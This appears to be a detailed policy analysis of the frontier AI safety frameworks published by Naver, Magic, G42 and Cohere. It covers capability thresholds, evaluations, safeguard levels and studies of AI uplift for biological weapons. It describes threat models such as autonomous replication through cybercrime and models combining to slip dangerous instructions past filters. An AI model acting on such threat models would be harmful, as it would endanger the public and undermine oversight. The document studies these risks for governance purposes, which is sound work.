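The chatbot that can explain nerve agents would probably count as a general service with a broad scope. Naver would have to set up suitable safety measures before launch, much as under the 2024 matrix, but the instruction to withhold deployment is gone. The change is clearer in the strictest cell, which read "do not deploy" in 2024 and now calls for an impact assessment and continued evaluation. Naver writes that its evaluations determine whether a service "meets our safety standards", and presumably a service that fails them does not launch. But Naver does not publish the standards or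 promise anywhere in the document to hold a service back.

Naver has dropped the loss-of-control category, the quarterly review and the sixfold rule. It explains that it built the new categories on the misuse risks of the 2024 framework, but does not mention the loss-of-control risks. The timing is odd, because in its closing pages the company describes services that "autonomously reason and act" within limits set by their users. It also promises to examine risks that "need to be newly defined", though it had already defined one of them, loss of control, in 2024.

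### Why Naver changed course

One of Naver's three reasons is that services have become more complicated. In 2024 a single large model typically handled every request, whereas services now combine large and small models, some of them from other companies. Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, made this argument when he presented version 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). It is a good reason to review services, because two models that are harmless separately can fail together, for instance if one finds dangerous instructions on the web and the other rewords them so that a filter misses them. But Naver still trains its own models and could review them as well as its services, so this is a poor reason to stop reviewing models.

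Another reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and is the source of the "special domain" category. A company that must sort its services by legal category will naturally want internal rules that use the same categories.

Product strategy is probably the main reason for the change. Naver's "On-Service AI" strategy is to build AI into its existing services, such as search and shopping. One result is a new search assistant, the AI Tab, which Naver put through the review process that accompanies version 2.0. According to Lee's *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (2026), Naver chose to draw on its own services for the AI Tab instead of competing with the largest technology companies on general-purpose models. In January, its subsidiary Naver Cloud had also failed to get past the first evaluation in a government project to build independent Korean models, as Asiae's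 *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported. A quarterly search for signs of human disempowerment may therefore have seemed remote from Naver's work. Naver could also point to the footnote that limits the Seoul commitments to frontier models.

### Severe risks under the new text

Version 2.0 could still cover some severe risks. If someone planned a biological attack with help from Naver's search assistant, the harm would fall under one of the nine categories, life and physical safety for members of society. Teams that develop models also have to follow the new framework. But Naver does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or catastrophes in it. Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments asks for both thresholds and examples. The 2024 framework had no usable thresholds but gave two examples, human disempowerment and biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 has neither thresholds nor examples,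 and because it does not promise to withhold a service, it no longer meets even the deployment half of paragraph IV.

It seems unlikely that the 2024 framework is still in force. Naver presents version 2.0 as the next stage of the same framework, and "Beta" is an odd label for rules that a company still expects its staff to apply. However, Naver still hosts the 2024 framework under the name of the new safety centre, and does not state in version 2.0 that it has withdrawn the old rules.

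Naver has become more transparent. It promises regular progress reports and advice from independent experts, and *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) described it as combining its own evaluations with outside checks. On 16 September 2026, the company issued a progress report on how it applies version 2.0 to actual services (정, 2026, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*). The work involved 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks, according to 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026). Naver manages these risks service by service because the same model can pose different dangers in search, shopping or weather forecasts. Even thorough checks of this kind can miss a dangerous ability in the underlying model if none of the services uses it.

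Naver is now deliberately building a dangerous ability, cyberattack, into some of its AI models. In September 2026 the South Korean government chose Naver Cloud to develop AI models for cybersecurity, as 김 reported in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발* (2026). The company plans models in the 700-billion-parameter class, based on HyperCLOVA X and LG AI Research's EXAONE, and will strengthen some for attack and others for defence. It has committed 4,000 of its own AI chips, worth about 200 billion won, to the project, according to 장 in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (2026).

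Under the 2024 matrix, an attack model would clearly have had a special purpose, so Naver would have had to restrict it to authorised users or not deploy it. Under version 2.0, Naver would at most have to carry out an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards, and only if the model's use fell within the special domain. The impact assessment covers how a service affects its users and the public. The main dangers of an attack model are probably that someone steals it or that a legitimate user uses it against the wrong target. To manage these dangers, Naver would need to measure how well the model breaks into defended networks and decide how closely to guard its weights. Neither version of the framework covers these points, though the government may well set its own security conditions for the project.

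## Magic: a coding benchmark score as the trigger

Naver left its teams to judge when a model needed guardrails, while Magic, a San Francisco start-up that trains models to write software, set a numerical threshold. Its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) allowed it to put off designing evaluations for dangerous capabilities until one of its models scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems.

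Magic had only 23 staff in August 2024, but it had 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips and $515 million from investors, according to its *100M Token Context Windows* (2024). CapitalG, one of those investors, describes the company in *Magic* as a public benefit corporation that aims to build and safely deploy "aligned, superhuman AGI". Sequoia Capital, another investor, says Magic's goal is to automate AI research and code generation.

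The policy was public by August 2024, when METR mentioned it in a footnote to the first edition of its survey of safety frameworks. Magic signed the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, so it had written its framework at least five months before promising to publish one.

### From the score to the halt

Magic checks the score at the end of each training run. If a model exceeds 50 per cent, the company must add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" to its policy before it develops the model substantially further or releases it. If the evaluations are not ready by then, Magic halts further development until they are.

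If a training run produces a model that solves 44 per cent of the coding benchmark's problems, Magic can release it and start the next run without testing its knowledge of pathogens. If the next model solves 58 per cent, Magic needs evaluations for four kinds of danger, and development stops if its staff have not written them. Staff use these evaluations to check whether the model has passed a "red-line" in any of the four areas. If it has, Magic adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for cyberattack tools or filtering its output. In the worst case, Magic delays or pauses development until it has mitigated or contained the dangerous capability.

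Magic's halt for missing evaluations is unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2024 to stop when a model was dangerous and the safeguards were inadequate, which someone must first establish. Magic's halt depends on a test score and on whether evaluations exist, so the company cannot avoid it by failing to look for danger. Magic keeps some discretion because it decides whether the evaluations are "adequate".

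Magic explicitly promises to run the evaluations before releasing models that "exceed the current frontier of coding performance". A model that solved 58 per cent in late 2026 would be far below that frontier. Its score would require Magic to write evaluations, and Magic would presumably run them on that model, but the explicit promise would not apply.

In March 2025, METR found seven of its nine common elements of a safety framework in Magic's policy. The missing two were conditions for halting deployment and a commitment to elicitation. The finding on deployment seems too harsh, because METR itself had described the policy in 2024 as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without first evaluating them and putting mitigations in place. The missing commitment to elicitation is more serious because it affects both the trigger and the later evaluations.

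Magic also set thresholds on private coding benchmarks. Its engineers must alert the leadership and the board if a model exceeds the thresholds on the public and private tests. Private tests can cover skills that LiveCodeBench misses, and a model cannot have learned the answers from the web, but outsiders cannot check the results.

### What a LiveCodeBench score means

LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests on the sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A typical problem is a puzzle, described in a few paragraphs, that the model must write a program to solve. The program has to pass tests that the model has not seen, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

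Each problem is labelled with the date of its contest, because solutions soon appear online and end up in the training data of later models. A model whose training data ends in March 2024 may have been trained on the answers to problems from 2023, but not on those from May 2024. It could score 65 per cent on the older problems and 45 per cent on the newer ones. Magic's duties would then depend on which months' problems it chose, because the sentence that sets the trigger does not specify any. The difficulty of the problems also varies from month to month.

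METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, lists a score of 48.8 per cent for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April to June 2024, with one attempt at each. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, when it was among the best coding models available. Magic's threshold was therefore just above a leading public model's score. This was probably deliberate, since Magic introduced the threshold with the words "Based on these scores".

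A difference of 1.2 percentage points is too small to mean much, however. If a two-month window contains 100 problems, the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about five points, so two equally good models could easily land on opposite sides of the line. The score also depends on how the model is run. Magic called computation at the time of use "the next frontier in AI", and imagined customers spending $100 and ten minutes on a single software task. A model that solves 45 per cent of the problems with quick answers might solve well over half if it has time to reason and check its work. To make the trigger precise, Magic would have needed to specify which months the problems came from, the number of attempts and the computation allowed for each problem.

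Public models passed 50 per cent soon after the policy appeared. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, it reported a score of about 66 per cent on problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and about 54 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini, available since September 2024. By June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) was reporting 87.7 per cent for its MAI-Thinking-1 on version 6 of the benchmark. These scores come from different sets of problems, so they show the trend only roughly, but a model that just passes 50 per cent today is clearly far behind the leaders.

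An advantage of a fixed score over the relative definition of "frontier" in the Seoul commitments is that Magic could not escape its duties merely because its competitors had improved. Magic could still raise the threshold, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts, if public evidence emerged that more proficient models could "freely proliferate" without significant catastrophic risk. The wide circulation of R1 is some evidence that models of its ability can do so, but it would be weaker evidence for a Magic model with the same score and unusual skills.

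Magic's LTM ("long-term memory") models are meant to reason over an unusually large amount of text at once, as many as 100 million tokens, or about ten million lines of code. An attacker could give such a model the entire code of an operating system and ask it for flaws. LiveCodeBench's contest puzzles fit on a page or two, so the benchmark would barely measure this ability. It is also a poor guide to biology. In its template, METR uses LiveCodeBench as an example of a test for AI research only, and suggests separate benchmarks for biology and cyberattack.

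Checking only at the end of a run is also risky for a company that scales up quickly. In August 2024, Magic described a prototype that was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models and whose coding was "not good enough yet". It said it was already training a large model on a new supercomputer. 8,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Magic could therefore have gone from a model far below the trigger to one far above it in a single run, without a check.

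### The four threat models

Magic described a level of capability for each kind of danger at which it would need strong mitigations:

| Threat model | Capability level |
|---|---|
| Cyberoffence | The model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) or break critical infrastructure; it helps someone obtain classified information from a major government; or it gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computation, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
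| AI research | The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Given its own weights and told to do so, the model can keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies |
| Biological weapons | The model helps a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or helps an expert synthesise a novel biological threat |

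Magic called these levels "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed evaluations with expert advice before deploying frontier coding models. So in 2024 it had a numerical trigger for developing the evaluations but had only roughly described the levels they would test for.

The AI research level is the closest to Magic's business, since the company wants to automate AI research and will eventually cross the level if it succeeds. But the level is higher than the one Anthropic set in October 2024, which started at the work of an entry-level researcher, and Magic did not quantify "dramatic" as Anthropic did.

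The replication level covers what a model can do when instructed, not whether it hides its abilities from its developers or resists correction, so Magic addressed only part of the loss-of-control problem. In biology, a model that helped a novice produce anthrax might not meet the "viable pandemic agent" criterion, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Magic's broader description, however, covers any expert-level guidance that makes biological weapons more accessible or more severe. Magic did not include chemical weapons.

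Magic's cyber level has the most detail. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had two cyber thresholds, which METR quotes. A model crossed one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, and the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

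For attacks on infrastructure, Magic's threshold would probably apply earlier than Google DeepMind's, because Magic described the attacker as a talented student with $1 million to spend on computation, who would need less help from a model than most amateurs. Google DeepMind was stricter about simpler attacks. A model that could break into small clinics and hold their records to ransom without human help would meet Google DeepMind's threshold but might not fit any of Magic's descriptions. Magic also covered attackers who are already experts, whom Google DeepMind did not mention in its thresholds.

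Magic did not fix a baseline for the tenfold fall in cost. If a skilled team normally spends $300,000 to find a serious unknown flaw in a phone's operating system, a model that cut the cost to $30,000 would reach the level. But if the team already has the best public AI tools, one more model may save it little. Google DeepMind set the AI technology and tools of 2024 as the baseline for its own tenfold reduction, which it added in February 2025.

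Magic tied its security measures to the same four threat models. It promised to make its weights extremely difficult to steal for criminals and other non-state attackers, and eventually for states, and to restrict access inside the company. It would take these measures "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in the threat areas. Waiting until then is late, because strong security takes time to build and a thief could copy the weights in the meantime. Magic was at least preparing in August 2024, when it advertised for a head of security and wrote that sufficiently advanced AI should be treated with the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry.

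### Magic's record since 2024

Very little is public about what Magic did next. In August 2024 it announced LTM-2-mini, its first model with a 100-million-token context. The main results it published were for HashHop, its own test of whether a model can follow chains of random character strings scattered through a long text. At 100 million tokens, the model's recall was 85 to 95 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate steps. These results are evidence about the model's memory, but little evidence of whether it could solve a contest problem or attack a network.

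*Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that by January 2026 Magic had released no product, given outside developers no access to its models and published no research papers. It suggests that long context had become less relevant now that models could reason and use software tools. Magic still seems to be training models. *Magical Labs*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, refers to research from September 2026 claiming a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency and "trillion-parameter scaling".

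No Magic model has a public LiveCodeBench score. Magic promised to describe its full set of mitigations publicly by the time it finished implementing the policy, but it set no date for finishing. It does not appear to have published that description or the detailed dangerous-capability evaluations. Both were still promises when METR quoted the policy in March 2025, and no later version of the policy seems to be public.

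Magic may not have broken its policy, because the evaluations are not yet due if every model it has trained scored below 50 per cent. That was plausible in 2024 but is less so now. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, which scored 87.7 per cent, has about a trillion parameters in total. If Magic has finished training a coding model of similar size, that model can probably solve at least half the problems. If it can, Magic should have added the evaluations to its policy or halted development.

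Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Anyone can download LiveCodeBench, but outsiders cannot run it on Magic's models because the company has not given them access. The policy requires Magic to report the scores to its board every quarter, but not to the public. If Magic published one score after each training run, with the test settings and the months the problems came from, its trigger would come close to the checkable threshold that the Seoul commitments call for.

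## G42: four levels of safeguards for deployment and security

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, described four levels of safeguards for deploying its models and four for securing them, but it defined the abilities that require them only in broad terms. Magic, by contrast, fixed a test score in advance and left most of its safeguards for later.

G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. It credited METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, with helping to shape the framework's governance and risk mitigation strategies. Neither the announcement nor the company's website shows who drafted which rule, but METR's influence is easy to see, since the framework contains all nine elements on METR's checklist. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's March 2025 survey, only those of Anthropic,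 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also had all nine.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. METR had identified the same elements in August 2024 from the policies of the three leading developers, so G42 had access to the checklist and one of its authors. METR also recorded only whether each element was present, not how strong it was. SaferAI had a double role too, because Stelling and colleagues were working there when they later graded the twelve frameworks.

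### Two thresholds

G42 set one capability threshold for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also crosses the threshold if it helps design new biological weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage".

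The part about beginners is close to OpenAI's "high" level of 2023. But OpenAI asked whether a model gave meaningfully better help than existing resources, whereas G42 named no baseline. Two G42 evaluators could therefore disagree about a model that only gathers what a patient student could find with a search engine. G42's threshold is also narrower. OpenAI's covered chemical weapons, so a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would cross it but neither of G42's thresholds.

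The cyber threshold is vaguer. A model crosses it if it can automate "powerful" attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" and those attacks could do "critical damage". Since every target is either secured or unsecured, the decision depends on the words "powerful" and "critical". If a model can hold small clinics' records to ransom, one evaluator might call the damage critical because patients could die, and another might call it ordinary crime. Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds from the same week would probably have covered this model. Under the Seoul footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and G42's wording falls short of that standard.

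G42 had no threshold for autonomy or manipulation. A summary on its website listed both as "potential future additions", although the press release named "autonomous decision-making risks" among the things that the thresholds assess. According to Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, G42 planned to cover autonomous operations in specialised fields in its internal risk analysis. But no finding about a model's autonomy would have triggered a safeguard under the framework. Nor would a finding about automated AI research, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds.

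### The eight levels

G42 defined most of its levels by the attacker that the safeguards must stop. The deployment levels protect against people who misuse a product, including through *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The security levels protect against theft of the weights and other sensitive data. The table combines the definitions in the framework with the example measures in G42's summary.

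| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For models with minimal hazardous capabilities. Basic safeguards, with nothing new required. | For models with minimal hazardous capabilities. Nothing new required, and the model may be suitable for open release. |
| 2 | Even a determined attacker cannot use jailbreaks to "reliably elicit" advice on CBRN weapons or to automate powerful cyberattacks. Measures: real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour. | A malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, is "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights or sensitive data. Measures: access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks. |
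| 3 | The safeguards resist "sophisticated attempts" at jailbreaking or other misuse. Measures: red-teaming, phased release, adversarial testing. | Security resists concerted attempts, with state support, to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets. Measures: encryption, access that needs more than one party, a network that trusts no user by default. |
| 4 | The safeguards resist even concerted attempts, with state support, at jailbreaking or other misuse. | Security resists concerted attempts, with state support, to steal the weights. |

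The deployment levels get steadily stricter: they are meant to stop first a determined attacker, then a sophisticated one, then one with a state's help. The security levels don't get steadily stricter, because levels 3 and 4 are meant to stop the same attacker and level 3 protects more, covering algorithmic secrets as well as weights. A company that met the definition of security level 3 would already meet that of level 4, which G42 calls "maximum safeguards".

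Security level 2 is also surprisingly demanding, since it covers state-sponsored organisations. Read literally, G42's second level out of four was stricter than RAND level 2, which Google DeepMind recommended for biological weapons. It was also stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3, which did not cover states that specifically targeted the company. G42 probably did not intend this, because it describes level 2 as "intermediate" and most of the level's listed measures are routine for a large company.

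Deployment level 2 has a different problem, which is that it covers some harms unrelated to either threshold. Besides weapons advice and cyberattacks, G42 included misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit images among the things an attacker must not be able to produce. A tester who could reliably get a model to write scam emails, which have nothing to do with either threshold, would have shown that the safeguards were below level 2. A company that treated every such failure as a breach would soon have to restrict most of its products, so staff will probably use their judgement about which failures count.

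G42 was also unclear about which safeguard level its thresholds require. It wrote that once a model reaches a threshold, the company will add "a more advanced threshold" that requires stronger safeguards, such as level 3. This implies that the two existing thresholds require level 2. But G42 also described deployment level 3 as suitable for models "approaching significant capability thresholds", which implies that a model past a threshold needs level 3 or higher. Level 2 is the more natural reading, because G42 would otherwise have no reason to add a threshold for level 3. If that is right, levels 3 and 4 had no threshold in February 2025. Anthropic had a similar gap at ASL-4.

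### From a benchmark score to a pause

Suppose G42 trains Sidra, an invented general-purpose model that is good at biology. The company first runs preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. It might use LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research, and compare Sidra with another developer's model that scored 60 per cent. Thorough evaluations have already shown that the other model is "definitively below" the biological threshold. If Sidra scores 52 per cent, G42 presumes that Sidra is below the threshold too and can release the weights without further testing.

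Sidra scores 71 per cent, so G42 can no longer rely on that presumption. If other preliminary results do not settle the matter, G42 has to carry out an in-depth evaluation. It promised to elicit the model's capabilities much as the leading developers do, using fine-tuning, carefully written prompts and software tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. G42 wrote only that it "may" also test a model in the language it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi. Such tests are sensible because a model can refuse a request in English and answer it in another language. No other company's elicitation rules in METR's survey mention languages.

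The evaluators might then ask students who have taken one biology course to plan the production of a pathogen, some with Sidra and some without. G42 did not prescribe this test or any other. The testing rules that METR quotes refer to "open-source and in-house benchmarks" without naming any. If the students with Sidra do well enough to convince the evaluators that it enables a beginner to develop a weapon, Sidra has crossed the threshold and needs level 2 safeguards for both deployment and security.

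For deployment, G42 adds monitoring and prompt filters and has testers attack them. If the testers can still reliably get weapons advice, under the framework "the model's deployment must be restricted". G42 did not define the restriction, so it could keep Sidra inside the company or sell it to a few laboratories whose staff it has vetted. For security, G42 checks whether a criminal or state-sponsored group could steal the weights. If it cannot make theft highly unlikely, it must pause "further capabilities development of the model". Finally, it has to define the more advanced threshold that Sidra's successors might reach.

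These two rules were among the firmest that any smaller signatory wrote. Unlike Google DeepMind, G42 used the word "must", and neither rule makes an exception if competitors carry on. However, the pause covers only "the model", whereas the one in Anthropic's October 2024 policy extended to any model of equal or greater capability. G42 could pause Sidra, leave its badly protected weights on the servers and start training a different model of the same size. The weights would be just as useful to a thief, because pausing development does not protect them.

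G42's press release was milder than its framework. In the release, the company promised additional safeguards, changes to a system's behaviour or limited deployment when a model approached a threshold, but did not mention pausing development.

The preliminary test is also a poor fit for some of G42's own interests. The group says its work extends to molecular biology, where developers build *biological design tools*, models that learn from data such as genetic sequences and propose new ones. Such a tool may be unable to answer a question in plain English, in which case it would score close to zero on LAB-Bench, far below a harmless chatbot, even if it could redesign a virus. G42's rule calls for "relevant" benchmarks, so careful staff would choose a different one, but good benchmarks for these tools are scarce. The company acknowledged that there was less research on evaluating them and wrote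 that it was still critical to develop measures "over time". METR's template for developers behind the frontier also warns that biological design tools may need more than its standard measures.

G42's framework is closest in overall design to the first version of Google DeepMind's, from May 2024. Both are built around identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting when models reach them, planning mitigations in advance and involving outsiders where appropriate. Both also divide mitigations into security and deployment, with several levels of each. G42 was less exact than Anthropic and OpenAI about when to test, because it promised evaluations "throughout the model lifecycle" without setting an interval.

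### The calendar and the record

G42 set itself a timetable, which few signatories did. The first six months were for setting up governance, basic security protocols and capability definitions. Months six to twelve were for expanding safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring, and later months were for continuous improvement and work with outsiders. If the timetable began on the day of publication, the first phase ended in early August 2025 and the second in early February 2026, so by December 2026 G42 had been in the final phase for about ten months.

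The order of the phases left a gap, because the level 2 safeguards include monitoring and red-teaming, which G42 did not plan to expand until the second half of 2025. If a model had crossed a threshold in March 2025, G42 would probably have had to restrict it for months while building those safeguards. The framework's rules allowed for this, and it was unlikely to happen because G42 had no model on Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs.

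G42 completed some of the first phase on the first day. It named the four members of its governance board in the press release and launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that compares AI models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Inception, the G42 company that built the underlying tests, could use such a platform to find the outside models that the preliminary test requires. But ranking models does not by itself show which score is too high. The leaderboard also covers chemistry, for which G42 had no threshold, so even the worst chemistry result would have had no consequence under the framework.

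The capability definitions are harder to credit. G42 placed them in the first phase, which suggests that it regarded the February 2025 wording as provisional and meant to make it more precise by August. It probably had not done so by the time of a later edition of METR's survey, in which METR listed version numbers for Anthropic's policy (2.2), OpenAI's (2) and Google DeepMind's (3.0) but none for G42's framework. This is only weak evidence that the text was unchanged, because METR did not number every company's document.

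G42 also promised a public transparency report with its main safety insights and risk assessments. According to the website summary, the reports would be annual, and Cabral described both public and internal ones. On that schedule, the first was due by about February 2026. G42 later cut its web page to a short introduction and a link to the framework, removing the phases and the promise of annual reports. The page doesn't link to a transparency report or evaluation results. G42 may have published a report elsewhere, but readers would expect to find it on the framework's own page.

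Open-weight models offer another way to check G42's record. The company had released the weights of some models before the Paris summit, and its summary linked open release to security level 1. Level 2 effectively rules out open release because it requires the company to keep the weights away from malicious people. The Seoul commitments contain no equivalent rule. Under this rule, whenever a G42 company releases a model's weights, it is implicitly judging that the model is below both thresholds.

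G42 could state that judgement in a few lines of each model's documentation, giving the benchmark scores and naming the outside model it used for comparison. Outsiders could then run the same benchmarks on the public weights to check the result. By then, though, G42 could no longer withdraw the weights if the model turned out to be above a threshold.

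## Cohere: a framework without thresholds for catastrophic risk

Naver, Magic and G42 each described some dangerous capabilities that would call for extra safeguards. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, set no thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other catastrophic capability. It argued that the research behind such thresholds was too immature to rely on.

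Cohere (2025) released version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks before the summit, so Cohere was slightly late. Cohere wrote in the announcement that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems businesses and governments face when they use AI today.

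### Likelihood and severity in business use

Cohere's staff first list what could go wrong with a model. Someone might use it maliciously, for instance to help with cybercrime, or it might cause harm in ordinary use by getting something wrong. They also list threats to the systems around the model, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be where a business would actually use the model. Cohere gave four illustrative ratings:

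| Harm | Business use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes (unintentional) | Summarising CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code (unintentional) | Writing code for developers who manage a company's private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse (malicious) | A user asks a writing assistant for stories containing abuse | Low | Very high |
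| Malware (malicious) | A user asks for code that could spread malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rated both malicious harms as low likelihood because employers normally control how staff use company systems. This reasoning is sensible but limited. A bank clerk who asks the bank's own assistant for ransomware is probably using a logged account and risks losing the job. Cohere added that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

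But Cohere did not define the steps of its scale, and it often cannot check the controls that the low ratings depend on. Many customers run its models in their own data centres or private clouds, where Cohere has no access to their data or computers and leaves monitoring to them. Where it can see how people use a model, it looks for malicious requests and cuts off accounts that abuse the system.

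Cohere is thorough about everyday security. It restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems, which fits paragraph III of the Seoul commitments. Before significant releases, it has outside firms try to break into the software packages that contain its models. It also tries to reduce unnecessary refusals, and points out that a model causes harm if it refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones. A bank choosing a supplier would probably learn more from these details than from G42's eight levels of safeguards.

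### The argument against speculative thresholds

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the threat model and the test behind it, and Cohere thought both were weak. A model may explain how to grow a pathogen more clearly than a search engine does, but its user may still be unable to obtain the pathogen, keep it alive or spread it. A company that holds back a model because of its score on a test of explanations makes a real sacrifice for an unknown reduction in risk. If the model passes, the company may feel safe without good reason.

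A hiring tool that marks down minority applicants can do harm at every firm that uses it, and researchers already know a good deal about how to measure that harm. A company with limited staff should therefore work first on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere wanted better methods for assessing long-term risks, but did not deny that they matter. Even OpenAI had called its own risk levels "speculative" in 2023.

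For evidence, Cohere linked to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues. Three of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and one worked for Mistral AI. The review examined two ways AI might make a biological attack more likely.

In one threat model, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. Peppin and colleagues found four studies of this. In the first, students without scientific training got potentially useful help from chatbots, but the study had no comparison group. In a RAND Corporation study with 45 participants, teams with a language model and the internet did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave few details.

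In the other, an attacker uses specialised biological design tools to make a pathogen more dangerous or to find a new toxin. Peppin and colleagues judged that these tools were still unreliable outside simulations, depended on scarce data and needed expert users.

Their main objection in both cases concerned the *biorisk chain*, the series of steps from an intention to an attack. An attacker has to turn an idea into biological data such as a genome, make a live organism from it, grow and test the organism, and release it. Information helps mostly with the early steps. They cite some estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

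This review gives good reason to distrust the biological thresholds of 2024, but it only weakly supports Cohere's decision to have no biological test at all. Cohere wrote that existing research "does not systematically compare" language models with tools such as the internet, yet three of the four studies in the review made that comparison. Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the possibility of biological harm "would be irresponsible", and called for continual assessment of each new generation of models. Cohere did not commit to assessing its own models in this way.

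### Biological uplift in later studies

The evidence has grown a great deal since Cohere published its framework, and the uplift for work done at a computer is now large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

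The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect for plans to recreate a virus from scratch. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that model-written protocols have since proved feasible in a laboratory.

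The results are weaker for laboratory work, the part of the chain that Peppin and colleagues said nobody had properly connected to information access. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone.

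That is the best experimental support for Cohere's position, but the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

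Model errors caused some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, and only 12 of them succeeded. Many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, so manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than these figures suggested. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been 41 per cent (12 of 29), not 21 per cent (12 of 56). Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift, though this is still a prediction.

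Researchers also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats practical skill as one of the main barriers for novices. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The barrier may well be high for a complete beginner but much lower for a biology student. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may benefit more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

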